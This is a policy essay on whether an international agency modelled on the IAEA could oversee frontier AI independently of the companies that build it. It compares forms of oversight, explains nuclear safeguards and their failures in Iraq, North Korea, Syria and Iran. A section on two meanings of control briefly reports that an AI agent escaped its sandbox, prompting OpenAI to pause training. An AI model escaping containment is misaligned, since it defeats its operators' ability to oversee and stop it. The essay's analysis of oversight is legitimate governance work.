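# An IAEA for AI? Whether International Control of Advanced AI Can Be Independent of the Companies That Build It

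## What it would mean for AI control to sit outside the companies

An "IAEA for AI" would be an international agency that inspects the most advanced artificial intelligence projects, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants. Heads of AI companies, the UN Secretary-General and some researchers have argued for some version of it, but none exists. The companies still make most of the decisions about which models to train, how large to make them and when to release them, within whatever limits their own governments set.

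The companies in question are frontier developers, meaning the companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come up most in this debate. Training a model takes compute, which means both the processing, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the specialised chips that supply it. The chips are expensive, fill large data centres and draw a lot of power, so they seem the easiest part of AI for an inspector to count. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing from the store as it would be if someone stole uranium.

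The IAEA is a treaty body, an organisation that states create by agreement and that has only the powers they grant it. It dates from 1957 and grew out of US President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, as Afina and Lewis (2023) recount in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states without nuclear weapons are not moving material from power plants and research reactors into military programmes. This system of records, measurements and inspections is called safeguards. The agency cannot punish a country or step in itself, as Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*; it reports what it finds, and governments decide what to do. Governments, not power companies, sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and they must then give its inspectors access to the companies' sites. This distinction matters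 for AI, though Wasil at one point overlooks it and credits the agency with making sure that companies keep to international agreements.

### How the proposal entered public debate

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that search nuclear history for lessons about AI, including one from 2015. The idea of an IAEA for AI reached a general audience later, on 22 May 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level AI.

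They wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such work. Any project above a set threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to guard it. Tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could follow. Models well below the threshold would be exempt. The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

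An authority with those powers would be much stronger than the IAEA, which cannot tell a country how many reactors to run. The three authors did not explain who would make an unwilling developer or state comply. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, partly because that would require something like a global surveillance regime. But an agency would need some of that surveillance too if it were to reliably detect secret projects above the threshold.

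Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he would be favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked that the IAEA rested on solid knowledge and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such a body (UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). At a Security Council debate in July 2023, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity and gave three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IISD summary, *Security Council Debates AI’s Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*). These bodies do very different work; the climate panel, for example, assesses research and carries out no inspections.

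Altman's version has also changed. In February 2026 he was still saying that the world may need something like an IAEA, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. By July he was proposing a US-led international forum, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The forum's leverage would be access to models and markets, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. This is quite different from an authority that every large project must answer to, including American ones. People who want an "IAEA for AI" may therefore want different kinds of bodies.

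Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent, credible oversight. President Trump had told the UN in September that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on shared limits to how capable their systems become, but it didn't name anyone to check those limits, as Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

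### Two meanings of "control"

Almost everyone in this debate wants humans to stay in control of AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by control. In the technical sense, it means that a model's operators can get it to do what they intend, tell when it is doing something else, and stop it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* uses the word this way when it says that powerful systems must remain aligned with human intent and "subject to human control". Control can also be political, meaning the power to decide whether and how anyone builds these models. Altman had this in mind when he told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as ABC News reported.

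Technical control of an AI system doesn't guarantee political control over it, or the reverse. A company could have a model that follows its instructions perfectly and use it in ways that no public ever agreed to. A treaty conference could deliberate for months and then permit a system that its operators later find they can't steer. One episode in September 2026 involved both kinds of control. By OpenAI's account, which Constantin relays, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The escape was a failure of technical control, and the company's decision to pause was political control exercised by a private company.

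A treaty body can provide political control directly. Suppose a treaty bars anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute without an agency's consent. If the agency refuses and the developer obeys, the agency has controlled whether the model is built, without needing to understand how the model works internally.

Technical control, by contrast, stays with the people who run the model, and the agency can only require them to have it. Suppose the same treaty obliges operators to be able to shut down every running copy of a model within ten minutes. Inspectors can watch a drill, read the logs and withhold consent if the drill fails. But they cannot make the model better behaved, and the off switch is in the operator's building.

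Those people may not know how to provide it. In its 2023 post, OpenAI treated making a superintelligence safe as a separate task from setting up the agency, and called it an open research question. If no adequate method exists, requiring developers to use one amounts to a ban, and the agency is again exercising political control. The agency could still help by giving researchers more time. Wasil similarly sees an international agreement as a way to make time for research on how to understand and control advanced systems, not as a permanent delay.

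### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" needs the same unpicking, because an overseer can be independent of a developer in one respect and at its mercy in another.

Legal independence means that the companies being overseen do not own, appoint or fund the overseer. According to Axios, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed that the industry fund a standards body for frontier models and that the US federal government oversee it. This body would not be legally independent, even if its staff were honest, because the industry would fund it.

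Independence of knowledge means that the overseer can find out what it needs without relying on what the companies choose to tell it. At the same 2023 briefing where he backed an agency, Guterres said that states and international organisations struggle to compete with the technology platforms scientifically and technically. Even an inspector with the right to enter every room learns little if only the developer's engineers can interpret what is in it.

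The power to compel is the ability to obtain access, or to have an activity stopped, against the wishes of the overseen.

Four sorts of overseer, as they would usually stand, come out like this:

| Overseer | Legal independence | Independence of knowledge | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety board | No | Weak, despite close access | Yes, if its charter grants it |
| A private evaluator working by contract | Yes, if others pay | Partial | No |
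| A national AI institute with voluntary access | Yes | Partial | None of its own |
| A treaty inspectorate on IAEA lines | Yes, from companies | Depends on treaty rights and instruments | Little without states behind it |

A safety board is a committee that a developer appoints to review models before release. Its members can question engineers informally and, if the charter allows it, block a launch the same day. Few outside bodies formally have this much access and power. But the company picks the members and can usually rewrite the charter, so the board's power is least secure when the company is determined to release a model. Unless the board has its own technical staff, it also relies on reports by the company's employees to understand the model.

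A private evaluator is a firm or non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons. It can have its own owners and money, and engineers good enough to find what the developer missed. Most of the rest depends on its contract with the developer, which determines which version of the model it gets, for how long, with which protections switched off, and how much it may publish. If it finds something unwelcome, the developer can choose not to renew the contract. If the developer also pays the fee, the evaluator loses its legal independence too.

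National AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced models. No developer owns them. Where access is voluntary, however, a developer can refuse it or grant it too late to be useful, and the institute has no remedy of its own, though its government may. In June 2026 a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly only after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Testing that a company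 accepts under such pressure is only weakly voluntary, but the pressure came from export controls and the officials who wield them. Without such an order, a tester could only have requested access.

A treaty inspectorate nearly reverses the safety board's pattern. States set it up and pay for it, so companies have no legal hold over it. States do, however, and one of them might itself be a frontier developer, which would then be helping to pay its own inspector. How much the inspectorate can know depends on what it inspects. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear materials have unique, measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect tiny traces of work that a government has tried to hide. Software has no comparable signatures, and they conclude that IAEA-style verification, which relies on evidence rather than trust, would not work for AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that developers train frontier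 models inside data centres with little outside visibility. In 2023, OpenAI hoped that chips and electricity would leave enough traces.

A treaty can give inspectors a right to enter, but they can't compel a state to let them in and can only report a refusal. Wasil describes nuclear enforcement as depending on the preferences of individual nations, above all the great powers. A similar inspectorate for AI could be independent of every AI company and know exactly what one of them was doing, yet be unable to stop it.

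### The question in its exact form

We therefore need to ask which kinds of independence a treaty body could have and which kinds human control of AI requires, because asking only whether the body could be "independent" is too loose.

Control of AI could be independent of the companies without being international. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because their makers had to answer for what they made, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. But aircraft, drugs and reactors are licensed mostly by national regulators, and the IAEA does not license reactors at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model's release, according to Axios. Given enough money and expertise,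 such an agency could have all three kinds of independence from developers in its own country, but it could not inspect a data centre in another. Whether human control needs a treaty body therefore depends largely on how far the danger from a model crosses borders, and on whether any government would restrain its own developers without a way to check what other governments were doing.

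## How the International Atomic Energy Agency checks on states

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Few wanted to give up the option of building a bomb unless they could verify that their neighbours had given it up too. They turned to the IAEA for this verification, although its founders had designed it mainly for another purpose.

### An agency that both promotes and polices

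States approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force the following July. Article II of the Statute, which is reprinted in full in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), asks the agency both to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to keep its help out of military use, though only "so far as it is able". The agency's 1965 inspection rules, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), explain that the two tasks were combined because the technology of peaceful nuclear power is "closely coupled" with the technology for making weapons material.

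The agency's founders expected it to work like a bank. Members would make uranium and plutonium available to it, and it would store and guard the material and supply it to projects it had approved. The Statute gives the agency its strongest powers over these projects. It can examine a reactor's design, require the state to deposit surplus plutonium with it, and send inspectors who have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who works with the material. But states mostly bought their nuclear supplies from one another, so the agency rarely had a supplier's leverage. Outside its own projects, it can apply safeguards only where the states concerned have asked for them. That condition matters for any proposal that uses these access rights as a model for AI.

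Promotion still takes up much of the agency's money. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the 2026 regular budget to verification. The programmes for nuclear power, for nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and the environment, and for managing aid projects get about €127 million in total. A separate fund for the aid projects themselves is expected to bring in another €129 million. An inspectorate whose parent body also promotes the industry has a conflict of interest. But many member states have no reactors to inspect and join largely for the cancer clinics and crop research. Without those benefits, they would have much less reason to submit to inspection.

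A board of 35 governments runs the agency. The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, elects 22 of them. The outgoing board picks the rest, and the Statute requires it to include the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency with the same rule would reserve seats for the United States and China. No company has a seat on the IAEA's board. The Director General and the staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and they must not disclose any industrial secrets they learn. The IAEA is therefore legally independent of the nuclear industry, though governments control the Director General through the board.

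### The bargain behind the inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, gave the agency most of its present work. Thomas and White (2026), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards to Prevent Clandestine Nuclear Weaponization*, sum up the treaty's aims as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, promoting peaceful cooperation and advancing disarmament. These aims form a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material as proof. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear energy and can expect help with it. The five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but they do not have to accept safeguards.

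The NPT itself has no inspection rules. Each state without nuclear weapons has to sign a separate comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and nearly all of these follow a model text from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. The state agrees to declare all its nuclear material, and the agency has the right and the duty to check that none of it goes into weapons. The model also protects the state and its industry, and it allows far narrower access than "all places and data". Routine inspectors may go only to agreed points in a plant, the state can turn down an individual inspector, and the agency must avoid hampering the plant's work.

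This model works well for material a state has declared and poorly for material it has hidden. After inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, member states drew up the Additional Protocol (model text INFCIRC/540, 1997). A state that adopts it must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. Signing a protocol is voluntary for most states, but the treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to do so, according to a safeguards tutorial by NTI, a US non-profit.

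By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In the other 47, the agency had only the older, narrower rights.

Both documents bind only the state, so a company's duty to keep records and admit inspectors comes from national law, which the government has to enforce. If a plant manager refuses to let inspectors in, the agency takes the matter up with the government. A government that wants the inspection to succeed can make the company comply, but inspectors get no such help when the government and the company are hiding something together.

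### One inspection cycle

The work starts with the operator, such as a company that makes reactor fuel. It divides its plant into accounting zones, weighs and analyses each batch of material that enters or leaves a zone, and records the results. About once a year it stops work, cleans out the equipment as far as it can, and counts all the material it has.

The operator sends its figures to a national authority, which every state with a comprehensive agreement must run and which is called a state system of accounting and control. The authority checks the figures and reports changes in stock to the IAEA, normally by the end of the following month. It also sends a full balance after each annual count. In the European Union, Euratom does much of this work.

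IAEA inspectors then visit the plant and compare its ledgers with the state's reports. They count the containers, pick some at random, and use radiation detectors to identify the material inside without opening them. They also take small samples from a few for chemical analysis, because detectors reveal an empty drum more easily than one missing a few per cent of its contents. Some tests apply to only one material. For example, spent fuel in a storage pond gives off a faint blue light, and in the past year or so the agency has approved a floating robot that photographs the glow to confirm that the fuel is there.

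The samples go to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to others in a network of 26 laboratories run by member states and the European Commission. The swipes that inspectors take from walls and equipment go to the same network, because tiny particles on them can reveal that a plant has handled material the state never declared.

Before they leave, inspectors close containers and valves with numbered seals that nobody can open without leaving a mark, and they service the agency's cameras. If the seals are intact at the next visit and the cameras show nothing unusual, the inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said in June 2026 that inspectors returning to Iran after the war would first check whether the old seals were intact (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief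 says*). Much of the equipment now sends its data straight to headquarters. In Canada, image-recognition software helps inspectors review the footage from seven plants.

Inspectors therefore start with numbers from the plant's staff, but they can test them with their own instruments. This makes their knowledge largely, though not completely, independent. According to the IAEA report, national authorities supply some of the cameras they share with the agency and have helped write software for reviewing the data. So the agency needs ways to verify that nobody has altered the data from equipment it did not buy.

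Back in Vienna, a group of staff assigned to the country combines these results with satellite images, trade data and open publications. The group also lists the ways the state could get enough material for a bomb, including secret plants, and estimates how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as "near term", and short routes that involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium get the most inspection. These estimates depend partly on member states, because experts from 13 governments and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant. By mid-2025 the agency had used the latest version of this method for 45 states, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

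The agency draws a conclusion about each state once a year. The strongest is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, which the agency draws only if it has also looked for hidden material and found no sign of any. Only states with both agreements can receive it. A state without the Additional Protocol can get only the weaker finding that its declared material stayed in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025 and that the agency was still working towards it for another 63.

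States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. The original version suspended so much that the agency now refuses to draw any conclusion about the states that still use it, which numbered 13 in mid-2025. These states are unlikely to be building bombs, but the agency is right to admit that it hasn't checked.

### The arithmetic of missing plutonium

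Counting works well when the material comes in large solid pieces. A fuel assembly is either in its rack or it isn't. It works less well in plants that handle powders and liquids, which stick to pipes, evaporate into filters and differ slightly from one sample to the next. For each accounting period at such a plant, the inspectors work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

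Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and counts 506 kg at the end. By its books it should hold 510 kg, so 4 kg is unaccounted for. This figure is rarely exactly zero, and it can be negative, which means the plant counted more plutonium than its books show. The IAEA routinely evaluates this figure for every plant of this kind that holds or handles more than one significant quantity.

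A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material someone would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. The agency also sets timeliness goals, the periods within which it hopes to detect that such an amount has gone missing. These roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into the core of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
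|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The agency can relax the goals for states that have received the broader conclusion. For scale, the IAEA estimate in Kelly is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the war, or about ten significant quantities.

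A large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, might handle 8 tonnes of it a year. If the measurements for the yearly balance have an uncertainty of 1%, about what the agency has long expected of such plants, the error is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The plant could lose enough plutonium for several bombs, and the loss would look like ordinary measurement error.

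The 80 kg is one standard deviation, so a plant that has lost nothing will quite often show a shortfall of that size by chance. To keep the risk of a false accusation to no more than 5%, the agency has to ignore any shortfall below about 1.65 standard deviations, or 130 kg. A theft must then be about twice as large, some 260 kg or more than 30 significant quantities, for the agency to have a 95% chance of catching it. To catch the loss of a single significant quantity with the same confidence, the plant would need to measure its yearly throughput to within about 0.03%.

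More frequent balances help detect sudden thefts, but not gradual ones. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, so a 1% measurement error is less than 7 kg, and a sudden loss of about 22 kg would stand out, leaving aside errors in measuring what is still in the pipes. But a thief who takes 700 g a month collects a bomb's worth in a year without ever causing a noticeable shortfall. Adding the months together doesn't solve this, because although random errors partly cancel over a year, a badly calibrated tank produces an error in the same direction every month, and those errors add up.

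Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this criticism in 1990, in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, and it has persisted. Critics of reprocessing conclude that inspectors cannot properly safeguard a large plant. Defenders answer that inspectors never rely on the balance alone, and that seals and cameras are essential. A camera over a door doesn't measure plutonium, so the 1% error doesn't affect it. It can record someone carrying out 8 kg even when the ledger would show no loss. Sensors on tanks and pipes can likewise detect that liquid has moved when the operator has reported no transfer.

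The agency's plans suggest that it accepts Miller's calculation. It jointly runs a laboratory at the Japanese reprocessing site at Rokkasho, so that samples don't have to be sent to Austria. For the plutonium fuel factory that Japan is building, the draft plan relies "extensively" on measuring and monitoring equipment that runs without an inspector present, according to the IAEA report. Better cameras don't change Miller's calculation, which is still correct. Their contribution is hard to quantify because no formula converts a lack of suspicious sightings into kilograms of material, and they cover only the routes that someone thought of in advance.

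### What the system costs

The IAEA had 181 member states in December 2025 and employs about 2,500 people, according to CNN. A state can accept inspections under a safeguards agreement without belonging to the agency. Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the agency, writes in *Viewpoint* that 192 states are under safeguards.

In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 inspections and other visits, collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. IAEA figures for 2023 show slightly more visits, 3,136, but only 1,768 images, so the extra effort has gone into remote monitoring. The agency has few inspectors. An IAEA publication with data from 2021 counts about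 870 staff in the safeguards department, of whom roughly 275 regularly carried out inspections.

The IAEA monitors more than 240,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb (IAEA, 2025). Its verification budget of €171.4 million works out to about €700 a year for each potential bomb. This is very cheap, and member states intend to keep it that way. They held the total regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, and rejected the inflation increase the agency had first proposed.

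States fund that budget according to a scale based on the UN's, so no nuclear company pays for an inspection. But the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that new instruments and methods increasingly depend on voluntary gifts, mostly from governments. The safeguards department now wants to explore a fund that could also take money, services or equipment from private firms for "innovation projects". Companies still wouldn't pay inspectors' salaries, and the sums might be small, but the fund would be a step away from legal independence. The agency is considering it because governments will not pay more.

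The department also needs the industry's help. It encourages companies to design new reactors with inspection in mind, leaving room for cameras and seals. Madden presents this as good for both sides, and it probably is, because inspectors who see the plans early know the plant better and companies avoid the higher cost of adding the equipment later.

### From a finding to the Security Council

Most discrepancies that inspectors find turn out to be mistakes, and the agency settles them with the national authority by asking for corrected figures or another visit. If the answers don't satisfy the agency, it can ask for a special inspection, though the state can refuse. A special inspection may go beyond the places inspectors usually visit.

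Under the Statute, inspectors report serious cases to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The board decides by a simple majority whether the state has broken its agreement, and no member has a veto at this stage. But the members are governments, and they may weigh their alliances along with the evidence. If the board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct the violation immediately and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

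Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board can refer a state to the Security Council when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. Shutting inspectors out therefore does not protect a state from referral. According to IAEA (2026), the agency warned Iran in a January 2026 letter that it could not rule out diversion without reports and access.

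The agency's own penalties date from when its founders expected it to supply nuclear materials and equipment. The board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds majority if the board recommends it. These penalties have little effect on a state that never relied on the agency's help, and the agency has no power to seize plutonium or shut down a plant.

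The Security Council can do much more. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, and other articles allow it to authorise force. It can also attach consequences to the agency's findings in advance. In its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal, included in the NPT Briefing Book (2026), the Council decided to end seven earlier resolutions as soon as it received a particular report from the IAEA. That report had direct legal effect only because the Council had already agreed that it should.

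The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a Security Council resolution, so one can pass only if all five consent or abstain. They are also the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. If one of them protects the offender, the matter goes back to the IAEA's board, which can do little except stop sending aid.

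## Where nuclear inspection has fallen short

Nuclear inspection can fail long before a case reaches the Security Council. Its worst failure was in Iraq, where inspectors regularly visited the main nuclear site in the 1980s but missed the bomb programme under way there.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. About twice a year, inspectors checked the reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and always found it there. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile trying several methods of enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the agency didn't know about. Under the standard agreement, routine inspectors had no right to look into the other buildings. One of the methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had given it up after the Second World War because it was so inefficient,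 and few analysts thought to look for it.

The programme was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The Security Council made inspection of any site a condition of the ceasefire, and inspectors found the magnets within months, with help from a defector and American intelligence. They later learned that in 1990 Iraq had also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the fuel the agency was counting.

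In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could ask for special inspections at undeclared places. It also asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began to use intelligence from governments. These reforms and the Additional Protocol were improvements, but they work only in states that comply with them. Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the early-notice rule in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). An AI agency that counted chips only in the data centres that governments declared could miss a secret project in the same way.

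### North Korea's refusal and exit

In North Korea, the inspectors did notice that something was wrong. When they first arrived in 1992, the government told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Some of the plutonium in any batch slowly decays into americium, so inspectors can use the ratio between the two to work out when the plutonium was separated. Their samples gave several dates, so North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more than once, and nobody outside the country knew how much it had.

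American satellite photographs pointed to two disguised waste stores that might have settled the question. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to reconsider.

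North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea removed the seals, expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the agency asked to see the waste stores.

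A state that leaves a treaty keeps whatever it built while it was a member. Under an AI treaty, this would include its chips and model weights, so other governments might have only the notice period to respond.

### Syria's reactor

The IAEA did not know about the building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour until after Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium when Syria let them visit in June 2008. Syria refused their requests to return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, which Syria should have declared. The board referred the case to the Security Council the next month, with Russia and China voting against, but the Council took no action.

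There was no longer a reactor to stop, so inaction had few immediate consequences. But the Council did not penalize Syria for hiding a reactor and obstructing the investigation. Wasil notes that Russia also blocked stricter measures in the Council over Syria's chemical weapons.

### Iran from the first referral to the war of 2026

In 2002 Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors investigated and found a violation, and in 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, where the great powers acted together. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Wasil credits the sanctions with starting the talks that led to the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran agreed to keep its uranium below 4% enrichment, to hold no more than 300 kg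 of it and to accept much wider inspections. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. According to Wasil, the first Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and provided too little inspection, which the deal's supporters disputed. By then the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but it could not keep the United States in the deal. After the United States restored sanctions, Iran gradually exceeded the limits. In February 2021 it also ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

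On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated fully over nuclear material and work at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the board in a speech that November that inspectors had since returned to many of the undamaged plants (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed a new resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

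On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a war that was still flaring up in September. On 9 September the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger voting against (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the resolution's sponsors, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, called the referral a mandatory step that the board had delayed for more than a year to give Iran time.

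New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. But they could not veto the return of earlier UN sanctions in September 2025. Under the 2015 deal, those sanctions came back automatically if one of the parties complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI treaty could include the same provision. In Iran's case, though, the bombed plants stayed closed to inspectors even after the sanctions returned. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi was still urging Iran to open them, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

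### What inspectors can and cannot verify in Iran now

Since the war began, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. They were last there from 12 to 15 September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Here is the position by late November 2026:

| Subject | Last solid information | What inspectors can establish now |
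|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | Inspections in June and September 2026 | Whether its declared fuel is there |
| Uranium enriched to up to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Neither its amount nor its location |
| Seven bombed plants that held nuclear material | Checks before the strikes of June 2025 | Some outside damage, from satellite images |
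| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran's declaration of June 2025 | Neither its exact location nor whether it holds nuclear material |
| Centrifuges | Access to the workshops until February 2021 | Neither how many exist nor whether Iran is making more |

Despite the agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, inspectors had not seen Iran's for seventeen months. They had planned to visit the Isfahan enrichment plant on the day the first strikes began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and Grossi has said that much of the 60% uranium is probably in the same complex. Early in 2026, the agency could see from satellite images, without Iran's permission, that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance, but it couldn't tell what they were carrying.

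Iran's foreign ministry says that what others call non-compliance is a result of the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The strikes cannot explain the board's original finding, which came a day before the first of them and concerned conduct since 2019. They better explain why Iran now keeps inspectors out. In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also raised concerns about the confidentiality of inspection data, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit, and they accuse Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

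Iran had declared seven of the bombed plants, and the material inside them, to the agency. Even a government with nothing to hide might therefore be wary of declaring its largest data centres, because the list could reach a state willing to attack them.

### Brundage on the limits of an "IAEA for AI"

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, draws lessons from the strikes of June 2025 in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He likes the idea of such an agency, and thinks it would need credibility and access to the world's largest data centres. He argues that the IAEA largely had access and credibility in Iran, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". An agency for AI might therefore be necessary, but it would not be enough to prevent a crisis.

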